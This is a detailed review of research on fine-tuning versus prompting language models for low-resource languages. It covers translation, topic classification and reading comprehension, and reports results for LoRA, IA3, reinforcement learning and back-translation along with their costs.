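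For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference translation word by word. Both methods used the same prompts. These are Qwen3-4B's average chrF scores with all the material in the prompt:

| Training | Romansh varieties in the training data | Other Romansh varieties | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
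| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning for Romansh, including varieties the model was not trained on. But in five languages not included in this round of training (Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin), supervised fine-tuning halved the original score, while reinforcement learning raised it by almost half. The pattern was the same for Llama. Pretraining may well have included Wolof and Guarani, since both have text on the web.

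The gain did not come from better knowledge of the languages, because without the dictionary entries, sentences and grammar passages, Qwen averaged 13.4 on the five languages before training and only 11.9 after reinforcement learning. Adding this material raised the original model's average by about 5 points and the reinforcement-trained model's by about 15. After supervised fine-tuning, however, the material lowered the average from 13.6 to 9.2. The model may have adapted so closely to its training languages that it no longer wrote in the language given in the prompt. Its score on Kachin was only 1.3, which is too low for even a poor attempt at the language.

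To measure what each kind of material contributed, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with one part missing from both training and test prompts. These are the chrF scores for Kalamang:

| Material | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No parallel sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None of the three | 17.0 | 19.7 |

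Dictionary entries and parallel sentences each contributed 7 to 9 points even when the other was present, so neither can fully replace the other. Grammar passages contributed almost nothing, although the model had thousands of examples from which to learn to use them. The test was not entirely fair to grammar, because passages were selected for sharing letters with the sentence and did not necessarily contain the rule it required. Selecting passages by the constructions they explain might give a better result.

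Some translations into English did improve noticeably. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." After reinforcement learning, Qwen translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." The supervised version had Rustam wanting to wash his hands, and it left out that he felt cold.

Translation into the unseen languages is much further from being usable. An average of 26.8 probably means that many words or parts of words are right but a reader couldn't rely on the sentences. With a 10-shot prompt, Gemini had a similar average for Oro, and the native speaker found its translation worthless. Šnajdr and colleagues had no speakers check the output. They also used chrF both to train the models and to test them, so some of the improvement may be better imitation of spelling patterns.

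A dedicated translation model still does better in most of these languages. In Hus and Anastasopoulos's tests, No Language Left Behind averaged 32.1 chrF++ on Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. Qwen averaged 24.8 chrF on 100 sentences per language from the same test sets, and its chrF++ would probably be lower.

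## Does fine-tuning on the same sentences do better than prompting?

Fine-tuning on about a thousand sentences usually does much better than a prompt with no examples. But in the two main comparisons, it beat a prompt with ten well-chosen examples by less than two chrF points. Small models may gain far more from fine-tuning because they make poor use of examples in a prompt.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original matrix fixed and trained two thin ones alongside it:

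h = W₀x + (α / r) × BAx

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, and h is the list that comes out. W₀ is the original matrix, and A and B are the new ones. The rank, r, sets how thin A and B are, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they have 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The change can therefore respond to only 16 independent patterns in the matrix's input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a change this simple. On English tasks such as classification and summarisation, LoRA matched or beat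 full fine-tuning.

LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and at rank 4 the new matrices fitted in a 35-megabyte file. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

LoRA can also preserve abilities the model already had. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after training on programming instructions, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.41 on tests of its earlier abilities, while one tuned with LoRA scored 0.51. But after training on maths, the two scored almost the same.

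### What a few hundred sentences can teach

The number of trainable weights is not the obstacle. Bathla, Singla and Singla (*Back-Translation Still Matters*, 2026) trained 97 million LoRA weights on just 1,000 sentence pairs. Raising the rank adds more weights, but the model may not use them. Sawada and Goyal (*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, 2026) found that LoRA's changes to the model typically use far fewer independent patterns than the rank allows.

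Each training sentence shifts the model's weights slightly towards its own translation, and these small shifts add up for patterns that many sentences share. A word that occurs once gets one update per pass over the data, and after many passes the model may have memorised that sentence without being able to use the word in others. A word that never occurs in the training sentences gets no update, but tuning can still help with it if it appeared in the pretraining data, because a tuned model is more likely to write in the right language.

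More elaborate versions of LoRA don't seem to solve this problem. *Which LoRA?* (Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga, 2026) compared plain LoRA with four variants on 5,000 training examples and found no significant difference in Urdu, Swahili or Hindi. With every variant, English still dominated the model's middle layers, and other languages replaced it only towards the output. Other researchers have found the same pattern in multilingual models generally, so the tuning probably changed little about how the model processes these languages.

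### Google's fine-tuned Gemini

Caswell and colleagues trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on the SMOL translations for 50 passes, with one model for all the languages. Their best mixture also included the GATITOS word list, with about 3,900 entries per language. These are the average chrF scores for translation from English. The tuned models had no examples in the prompt:

| Training data | 80 SMOLSENT pairs | 73 SMOLDOC pairs | 38 pairs with a dedicated translator |
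|---|---|---|---|
| None, no examples | 35.6 | 36.9 | 40.2 |
| None, ten retrieved examples | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| SMOLSENT | 38.3 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| SMOLDOC | 35.3 | 39.5 | 41.2 |
| Both | 38.9 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Both, plus GATITOS | 39.4 | 41.0 | 42.1 |

Fine-tuning on the best mixture gained 3.8 points on the SMOLSENT pairs and 4.1 on the SMOLDOC pairs. But ten retrieved examples in the prompt gave more than half of that gain without any training. When both models had ten examples in the prompt, the tuned model led the untuned one by only 1.6 points. Judging by Kocmi and colleagues' data, human raters would usually agree with that ranking.

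A better training procedure might widen the lead. Caswell and colleagues deliberately kept the training simple, and they expect that training on fewer languages or adding some pretraining text would raise the scores. Quality fell sharply at the start of training before it recovered, which they take as a sign that the same data could give better results in a better set-up.

Tuning on some languages may also have damaged others. Training on SMOLDOC alone slightly lowered the average for the SMOLSENT pairs, from 35.6 to 35.3. The two collections share about 66 languages, so roughly 15 of the 80 SMOLSENT pairs had no documents to train on. If the shared languages gained two or three points each, as the SMOLDOC languages did on average, the other 15 must have lost ten points or more. Šnajdr and colleagues saw a similarly large drop when they tested their supervised model on languages it wasn't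 trained on.

### Do the two methods deliver the same information?

Adding ten examples to the prompt did not improve the tuned models' results. Caswell and colleagues concluded that prompting gives a model the same information as fine-tuning, but during translation instead of training. This is plausible because the examples and the training data came from the same collection.

Their own results allow a check. The program that chose the ten examples searched both SMOLSENT and SMOLDOC, even for models trained on only one of them. The SMOLSENT-trained model was not trained on SMOLDOC, so examples from SMOLDOC should have given it new information. Ten examples raised the untuned model's score by 2.4 points on the SMOLDOC pairs, but the SMOLSENT-trained model scored 38.8 with or without them.

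A more likely explanation is that the examples did not affect the tuned models' translations. The models had apparently been trained for 50 passes on prompts without examples. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the average is the same with ten examples as with none, and in the other three it differs by 0.1. If the examples had affected the translations at all, the averages would probably have changed more. An error in the test run could also have produced this pattern.

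*Contrast Matters* (2026) supports the idea that a model's use of examples depends on how it was tuned. Translation models tuned with random examples in the prompt made worse use of relevant examples than models tuned with none. Models tuned only with similar examples did worst when the prompt contained no similar examples.

### Gemma with and without LoRA

Lu and colleagues' experiment gives a different answer, because examples still helped after tuning. They trained Gemma 3 27B with LoRA on all 1,012 sentences in their pool, and separately on 250 of them. They then added examples from the same pool with BM25. These are the chrF++ scores for translation from English into Efik:

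| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, untuned | 19.8 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 3, LoRA on 250 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3, LoRA on 1,012 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| *Gain from LoRA on 1,012* | +7.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untuned | 31.3 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

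Training on 250 sentences helped less than putting five retrieved sentences in the prompt, and it made no clear difference when the prompt already had ten or more examples. Training on all 1,012 sentences added 7.5 points when the prompt had no examples, 1.9 points when it had ten, and less than one point when it had 25 or more. The gain with ten examples is close to the 1.6 points that Caswell and colleagues found with another model and other languages. For Ibibio, the gain also shrank, from 7.9 points with no examples to 1.2 with 250.

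In the last column, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 27.3 to 30.1 when the prompt included 250 sentences it had already trained on. This counts against the idea that prompting and fine-tuning supply the same information. Training probably taught the model the common patterns but taught many rare words too weakly for the model to use them. When a sentence in the prompt contains the right word, the model can copy it directly.

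The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Even after fine-tuning on 1,012 sentences and with 250 examples in the prompt, Gemma scored lower on Efik than Gemini did without either. In Ibibio, fine-tuned Gemma scored 26.4 and Gemini 25.0 when neither had examples, but ten examples raised Gemini's score to 30.1, above Gemma's best of 28.8. Lu and colleagues could not apply LoRA to Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API, so they couldn't test whether fine-tuning would have improved it too.

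Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, combined fine-tuning and prompting more directly by training Gemma 2 models on prompts that contained solved examples. For translation into Kurdish and Bemba, this gave small but consistent gains over prompting alone, and adding more sentences hardly helped. On 23 English reasoning tasks, the same method raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64% to 82% with about 150 examples per task. About a hundred examples can be enough to teach a model the rule behind a puzzle, but they cover very little of a language's vocabulary.

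### Adding untranslated text

More translated sentences would help, but they are expensive. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual tractor and machinery manuals, cites one company that needed at least 5,000 examples for fine-tuning. It also cites an older Llama model that translated best after training on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. A community with 1,000 translated sentences may have far more untranslated text.

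In October 2026, Bathla and colleagues tested a way to use such text called back-translation, which researchers developed before large language models. To train a model to write Swahili, it works as follows:

1. The program takes an original Swahili sentence, such as *ninasoma kitabu*, "I am reading a book".
2. The model translates it into English, perhaps wrongly, as "I read the books".
3. The program treats the two as a pair and trains the model to produce *ninasoma kitabu* from "I read the books".

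The mistake affects only the input, and the model still learns to write a correct Swahili sentence. Training for translation into English works the same way with the languages swapped. The program alternated one batch of real pairs with four batches of synthetic ones, and the model made new translations as it improved. When the researchers instead trained a model on its own translations into Odia, an Indian language with its own script, its errors reinforced each other. After three rounds, 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script.

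The table shows chrF++ scores for Llama 3.2 3B in Odia. "Same source" means that the test sentences come from the same collection as the training pairs. The synthetic pairs came from 40,000 sentences in each language:

| Training | Into Odia, same source | Into Odia, FLORES-200 | Into English, same source | Into English, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 5.0 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| None, five retrieved examples | 14.0 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
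| 1,000 real pairs | 25.1 | 18.0 | 46.6 | 37.4 |
| 1,000 plus synthetic, sampled | 41.3 | 22.3 | 55.2 | 34.9 |
| 1,000 plus synthetic, beam search | 45.4 | 24.8 | 61.3 | 43.1 |
| 10,000 real pairs | 40.9 | 21.7 | 59.7 | 39.3 |
| 10,000 plus synthetic, sampled | 46.4 | 22.5 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| 50,000 real pairs | 50.4 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 39.4 |

Fine-tuning easily beat prompting in Odia, where Llama wrote almost no usable text at first and five examples helped little. In Swahili, which Llama already handled better, five examples raised the FLORES-200 score for translation into the language from 38.9 to 39.4, while tuning on 1,000 pairs lowered it to 38.0. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for In-Context Learning in Low-Resource Languages*, also found that few-shot prompting tended to do much better than fine-tuning across five languages and seven tasks.

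Back-translation helped Odia more than nine thousand extra real pairs did, but its effect depended on how the synthetic pairs were made. Sampling, which picks each word partly at random, produced pairs that lowered FLORES-200 scores into English, probably because the model was learning to translate its own faulty Odia. Beam search, which compares several candidate translations and keeps the most probable, produced pairs that raised those scores.

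Scores on test sentences from the same source as the training data overstate the progress. Google's Gemini wrote the Odia side of that collection, so Llama partly learned to imitate Gemini. On FLORES-200, which human translators produced, even 50,000 training pairs raised the score for translation into Odia only to 25.3. Anyone with access to Gemini could also ask it for the translation directly.

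Other checks suggest that back-translation does help. When Bathla and colleagues replaced the 40,000 Odia sentences with ordinary web text, same-source scores into Odia still rose from 25.1 to between 32.6 and 37.8. Three annotators also ranked translations of 110 sentences into Odia and 110 into Sanskrit, without knowing which system had produced them. All three ranked back-translation first on average in both languages, ahead of training on 10,000 real pairs. Back-translation with beam search also beat continued pretraining on the same text in nearly every comparison.

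Back-translation still needs a model that can already translate a little. In Amharic, where Llama started near zero, it raised the score from 6.3 to 10.3, a 64% improvement, but the output was probably still unusable. The method also needs a fair amount of text, and few languages have 40,000 clean sentences online. A shortage of real pairs is less of a problem. With 100 real pairs plus synthetic ones, the model translated into Odia better than with 1,000 real pairs alone (20.7 against 18.0 on FLORES-200), though it was worse at translating Odia into English.

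### Why training into English failed

All of SMOL's scores are for translation from English. Caswell and colleagues first trained in both directions, and the model got worse at every task. They traced the problem to repeated English sentences.

SMOL's translators worked from one set of English texts, so when a model trains to translate from all these languages into English, the same English sentence is the correct answer many times. Caswell and colleagues put this at about 115 repetitions in each pass over the data, one per language. SMOLSENT covers 81 languages, which limits it to 81 repetitions per pass, but that is still up to about 4,000 over 50 passes.

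Suppose one of the training sentences is "The ferry to Zanzibar leaves at six." After a few hundred repetitions, the model can produce the whole sentence from the name alone, so using the other words in the input no longer reduces its training error. Given a new sentence about Zanzibar, it may write something about a ferry. *INVAR-Agri* cites later research that describes models producing fluent English that is less faithful to the input and copying training sentences in response to new inputs.

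When the model translates from English, the repeated English sentences are the input and each language needs a different output, so reciting one memorised sentence would not work. Caswell and colleagues suspect that repeated inputs also do some harm, but the model still improved overall.

Training on the same sentences in several languages doesn't always harm translation. *From Unaligned to Aligned* (2025) reports that translation improved in both directions when each training example contained the same sentence in more languages, up to 40, with the total amount of text held constant. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that tuning on more language pairs helped whether or not the pairs shared sentences. Both trained models to write many languages, whereas half of SMOL's original training had English as its only output. The damage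 therefore probably depends on how often a model has to produce the same sentence, rather than on whether languages share sentences.

Tuning a model for one language avoids this problem, since each English sentence then appears only once per pass. Bathla and colleagues trained on 1,000 Odia sentence pairs in both directions, and translation into English improved greatly. Smaller losses can still occur when a model already understands the language fairly well. Tuning lowered Llama's Swahili-to-English score from 48.5 to 46.1, and Bornschein and colleagues saw slight losses in translation from Kurdish and Bemba. They suspect that further training makes a model's English less polished.

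### What each method costs with 1,000 sentences

Training itself is cheap. Wijewardhana and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples in 46 minutes. At the $2.79 an hour that Lu and colleagues quote for renting a suitable graphics processor (GPU), a run of that length would cost about $2. A larger model would cost more, and the failed attempts that usually come before a good run would add to the total.

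Running the tuned model afterwards costs more. Renting a GPU at that price costs $67 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. One hour's rent would pay for roughly 900 to 1,400 translations from Gemini 2.5 Flash with 250 examples in each prompt, and several times as many with 25. Renting makes sense for someone translating a library of textbooks in large batches, but a clinic translating a few leaflets a week would be paying mostly for time when the machine is idle.

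Back-translation costs much more. Each run used eight GPUs for 48 hours with sampling or 72 hours with beam search, which comes to about $1,070 or $1,610 at the same rate. That could still be good value, because back-translation outperformed 9,000 extra sentence pairs, which would cost $9,000 if a translator charged a dollar a sentence.

Fine-tuning also normally requires setting aside some of the sentences to choose how long to train and how strongly to adjust the weights. Bornschein and colleagues avoid this by testing the model on each new example before training on it. Prompting needs less of this preparation, and the same 1,000 sentences can be used with a new model as soon as it comes out. LoRA matrices work only with the model they were trained with, so each upgrade requires another training run.

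For open models, Lu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning and then prompting without examples only to people who will use the model heavily and can accept mediocre translations. For small jobs, they consider retrieved examples enough. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when people can't prompt a commercial model, for instance in a village without a reliable connection or when medical records can't leave the building.

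## Do the methods work for classification and reading comprehension?

Fine-tuning on several hundred labelled sentences makes small models much better at classification in most languages with very little data, and it usually beats any prompt. It often fails when the model has hardly seen the language's script. In those cases, prompts with translated sentences can score higher, but probably because the English in them reveals the answer. The same prompts have barely helped with reading comprehension, where the English is much less useful for finding the answer.

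Classification needs less knowledge of a language than translation, because the model only has to choose from a short list and recognising one word may be enough. A sentence containing the words for "goal" and "referee" is probably about sport, whatever the rest means. In SIB-200, which has seven topics, a program that always gave the most common topic would have an accuracy of 0.25.

### Twenty languages and three small models

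*It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on SIB-200 in 20 languages. Five (N'Ko, Santali, Tamasheq, Tigrinya and Dzongkha) use scripts that are rare in training data. The other 15, including Wolof, Central Kurdish and Kazakh, use the Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic script.

The models were DeepSeek LLM 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been superseded. Each language had 701 training sentences and only 204 test sentences, so a single score is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

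To find languages that the models knew badly, Li and colleagues used information parity, a measure that Alexander Tsvetkov and Alon Kipnis introduced in 2024. It compares how well a model predicts the same text in English and in another language:

information parity = −log P(English text) / −log P(same text in the other language)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the text, so −log P is small when the model predicts the text well. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) explains that a ratio near 1 means the model encodes the language about as efficiently as English. Llama's ratio is 0.52 for Urdu and 0.15 for N'Ko, so −log P is almost seven times as large for a text in N'Ko as for its English translation. Li and colleagues describe the inverse ratio, but that would be above 1 for a language the model predicts poorly, and all their values are far below 1.

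On this measure, a model that gets worse at English scores higher, even if it has learned nothing about the other language. To avoid this, *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* took the English score from a separate English model.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

Every prompt asked in English for the topic of a text and listed the seven choices. The baseline contained nothing else. The other prompts added one of the following:

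- one to five training sentences with their English translations, but without their topics
- a word list with the English meaning of each word in the text
- the English words alone, in their original order, in place of the text
- a few labelled examples, which are training sentences with their topics, with or without English translations.

The researchers usually used BM25 to select training sentences by their word overlap with the text. For the word lists, they translated each word separately with No Language Left Behind.

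They fine-tuned with IA3, which had done better than LoRA in preliminary tests. Where LoRA adds matrices, IA3 only multiplies the numbers that come out of an existing one:

h = l ⊙ (Wx)

W and x are the original matrix and its input, as with LoRA, and l is a list of learned factors. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in Wx is multiplied by its own factor. All the factors start at 1, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. Training then strengthens some signals and weakens others. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs only 4,096 factors, compared with 131,072 new weights for LoRA at rank 16. These few factors can redirect what a model has already learned, but they leave little capacity for learning a new language.

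### Fine-tuning wins once the model knows a little

The table shows accuracy averaged over DeepSeek and Llama. It leaves out Gemma because Gemma's published scores for similar translated sentences are identical to Llama's in all 20 languages, which is almost certainly a copying error. "Weaker" languages are those that scored below 0.45 without help on all three models.

| Languages | No help | One random translated sentence | One similar translated sentence | Labelled examples | Fine-tuned |
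|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in rare scripts | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Eight weaker ones in common scripts | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Seven stronger ones in common scripts | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning is clearly the best method for languages written in common scripts. Li and colleagues report that, excluding the languages where it failed, it beat the best prompt by an average of 0.13 for DeepSeek and Llama and 0.08 for Gemma.

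Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap with English. Before fine-tuning, the two models averaged 0.80 in English, 0.27 above the stronger languages. When the researchers fine-tuned them on English as well, their English average rose to 0.93 and the gap shrank to 0.16.

Labelled examples help more than unlabelled ones in the stronger languages. In Kazakh, Llama scored 0.60 without help, 0.74 with labelled examples and 0.50 with a translated sentence. A model that can already read most of a text doesn't need a translation of another sentence, but it may still need labelled examples that show how the test separates topics such as travel and geography.

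The results for rare scripts are less uniform than the averages suggest:

| Language | Similar translated sentence, DeepSeek | Similar translated sentence, Llama | Fine-tuned DeepSeek | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N'Ko | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Santali | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Tamasheq | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Tigrinya | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
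| Dzongkha | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on languages with unseen scripts. This advice fits the results for N'Ko, where fine-tuning did badly with every model. But fine-tuning worked well for Dzongkha with all three models, and for Santali and Tigrinya with Gemma. Anyone with a few hundred labelled sentences in such a language should probably try more than one model before giving up on fine-tuning.

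### What a tokenizer does to Santali

Computers store text as bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, and a letter of Ol Chiki, the Santali script, takes three. A tokenizer starts from bytes and merges those that often occur together in its training text, so a common English word becomes a single token. If the training text contained no Ol Chiki, the tokenizer leaves each byte as a separate token, and a seven-letter Santali word becomes 21 tokens. The first two bytes are the same for every Ol Chiki letter, so about two thirds of those tokens carry almost no information.

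Li and colleagues measured this as tokens divided by bytes. The ratio is usually around 0.25 for English text. For Santali, it is 0.99 with DeepSeek's tokenizer, which means that almost every byte becomes its own token. A Santali text needs about 12 times as many tokens as its English translation.

This makes it hard to learn from 701 sentences. The English word "football" is one token whose meaning the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect it with the topic "sports". For the Santali equivalent, the model would have to recognise a long run of individually meaningless bytes after seeing the word perhaps once or twice. It can reduce its training error more easily by overfitting, or memorising accidental features of each sentence that don't help with new ones. In the languages that gained least, overfitting seemed to begin very early in training, and DeepSeek's final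 score on Santali was slightly worse than always guessing the most common topic.

A model can still learn from byte-level tokens. DeepSeek's tokenizer breaks up Tigrinya as badly as Santali, yet fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy in Tigrinya from 0.19 to 0.46. Its information parity is slightly higher for Tigrinya than for Santali (0.20 against 0.17), so it may have learned slightly more Tigrinya in pretraining.

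Gemma's results also suggest that both factors matter. Its tokenizer uses about five times as many tokens for Santali as for English and about six times as many for N'Ko, a small difference. But its information parity is 0.28 for Santali and only 0.16 for N'Ko, and fine-tuning worked only for Santali.

### Did the English give away the topic?

The translated-sentence prompt could improve topic classification in languages like Santali even if the model can't understand the language. One translated sentence raised Llama's Santali score from 0.15 to 0.50. BM25 picks the example because it shares words with the text to be classified, so the two are more likely to share a topic. If the example's translation is "The team won its second match of the season", then "sports" is a sensible guess for the text.

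The results with random sentences support this explanation. A random pair contains about as much Santali as a similar one, but random pairs left average accuracy in the rare scripts at 0.15. Giving the model two to five similar pairs instead of one didn't consistently help either. The shortcut may be especially effective on SIB-200 because its sentences come from FLORES, which usually takes several sentences from each article. Unless the split kept articles together, the most similar training sentence will sometimes come from the same article as the test sentence.

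The researchers also had Llama translate from these languages, with and without a few examples. The examples raised its score for translating Santali into English only from 16.8 to 17.9 chrF++. A model that had learned to read Santali from its prompt should also have improved more at translating it. The score for N'Ko rose more, from 9.7 to 16.1, but was still very low.

The word lists show the same problem more directly. No Language Left Behind could not supply usable word lists for N'Ko, Santali or Minangkabau in Arabic script, so a program made them by matching the words of each test sentence with those in its human translation. Accuracy rose to between 0.52 and 0.70. Li and colleagues warn that these lists may leak the correct translation, and left them out when comparing methods.

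The researchers also matched the Santali words at random with English words from the same translation, and accuracy hardly changed. It fell sharply when they used words from an unrelated English sentence. The model evidently relied on the English words and made little use of how they were paired with the Santali ones.

The Dzongkha results have a subtler version of the problem. Replacing each "word" with its English translation gave 0.68 with DeepSeek and 0.63 with Llama, among the best results for any rare script. But the program split texts at spaces, and Dzongkha doesn't put spaces between words. The pieces it sent to the translator were probably whole phrases or clauses, so the model may have received something close to a full translation.

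Ordinary word lists were less reliable. They raised Llama's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.66 in Central Kurdish, which the translation model No Language Left Behind translates fairly well. In Jingpho, which that model translates less well, they lowered accuracy from 0.31 to 0.21.

One result seems to count against the shortcut explanation. A labelled example states its topic, so it should reveal the answer more easily than a translation does. Yet labelled examples averaged 0.34 in the rare scripts, compared with 0.41 for the translated sentence. The layout of the prompt may explain this. With one labelled and translated N'Ko example, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.42 when the researchers moved the task description after the example. Wording also mattered, as Llama and Gemma refused to classify N'Ko and Santali when the request was worded one way but answered when it was worded another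 way. The 0.07 gap between labelled examples and translations is therefore weak evidence against the shortcut explanation, because changing the layout can make a larger difference.

Someone who needs to sort Santali messages by topic may not care whether the model understands them. But copying the topic of the most similar labelled sentence might work just as well as the prompt, without a language model, and Li and colleagues don't report that baseline. The prompt also depends on translated sentences about the same subjects as the new messages. Li and colleagues expect sentences from other sources to help much less.

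### Reading comprehension

A similar passage is much less likely to give away the answer to a question about a particular text. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama on Belebele, which covers 11 of their 20 languages. They used 600 questions for training and 207 for testing, with no passage appearing in both sets. The prompts contained either three similar passages with English translations or three solved questions. Random guessing would give a score of 0.25.

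| Language | No help | Translated passages | Solved questions | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Tigrinya | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Central Kurdish | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Kazakh | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Basque | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Urdu | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| *Average of all 11* | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Translated passages made no difference on average, and solved questions made the results slightly worse. The translated passages helped in some of the weakest languages, but Tigrinya's gain was only five more correct answers out of 207. Word lists didn't help either. Li and colleagues suggest that one or two telling words can be enough to identify a topic, while answering a question requires better translations of more words.

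Fine-tuning still worked, except in Tigrinya. However, the large gain in Basque may reflect Llama learning to handle four-option questions more than improving at Basque. Llama might have learned this equally well from English questions, but the study excluded training on English examples by design, so it doesn't test this.

### Training on the task or on the language

Two other studies seem to contradict each other about fine-tuning. Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU*, found that it beat prompting, even with very little data. Toukmaji and Flanigan found that prompting usually won, often by a wide margin. Most of the disagreement comes from what the training data contained:

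| Study | Training data | Languages with less data | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 701 labelled examples of the task | 20, five of them in rare scripts | Fine-tuning, except in some rare scripts |
| Razumovskaia and colleagues | 30 to 1,000 labelled examples of the task | Amharic, Marathi and several others | Fine-tuning |
| Toukmaji and Flanigan | Up to 25 million tokens of ordinary text, or 5,000 machine-translated instructions | Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese, Thai | Prompting |

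In their main test, Razumovskaia and colleagues had models sort requests from bank and hotel customers into 62 intents (what the customer wants) and pick out details such as dates. They fine-tuned models with fewer than 600 million parameters and prompted larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with up to 30 examples. In Amharic, a small model overtook GPT-3.5 after training on just 30 examples. In Marathi, 100 examples gave a small model a lead of about 3 points for intents and 20 for details, on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger lead for details makes sense because the model has to write them out in Marathi, whereas intents come from a fixed list of labels.

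Toukmaji and Flanigan did not train their models on the tasks, because they wanted models that could still do anything a user asked. They used Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2, all from 2023 and trained mainly on English. After training on other data, the models often stopped giving usable answers. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, prompted models gave one of the permitted letters 97% of the time, compared with 23% for models trained on ordinary text and 4% for those trained on translated instructions.

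The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Their settings may have made it worse. They took the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, from Llama 2's pretraining. But Llama 2's pretraining averaged each step over about 4 million tokens, while their runs on ordinary text used about a thousand, which made each step far noisier. These runs also made the models worse at predicting the test inputs in five of six tasks, even though the inputs were in the languages the models had just been trained on. The experiment is better evidence that this kind of training can go badly wrong than that it can't work.

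Prompting did better, but its results were also poor. In most tasks, the prompts had room for only one example. When Llama 2 had to decide whether one Hausa sentence follows from another, it was right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three options. It solved about 2% of the Hausa math problems. In one published case, the answer to the example in the prompt was 39, and Llama 2 repeated 39 for the next problem, whose correct answer was 18.

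The two studies' results agree where their experiments were similar. Razumovskaia and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on ordinary text in the target language, without any examples of the task. Its average accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another went from 30.5% to 30.7%, both below chance. Spanish speakers rated its writing much more natural afterwards (2.2 out of 3, up from 1.4) but hardly more useful (1.6, up from 1.4). So a few hundred labelled examples can teach a model a task in a language it partly knows, while ordinary text may only make its writing more fluent.

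Li and colleagues' failures with N'Ko and Santali don't contradict the success in Amharic either. Amharic has a rare script too, but that script was in the pretraining data of the multilingual models that Razumovskaia and colleagues fine-tuned. One of them was a version of XLM-R, an older model trained on about 100 languages. In results that Li and colleagues quote, a larger XLM-R scored 0.68 after fine-tuning on Tigrinya, which has the same script as Amharic, but no more than 0.27 on the other four languages in rare scripts.

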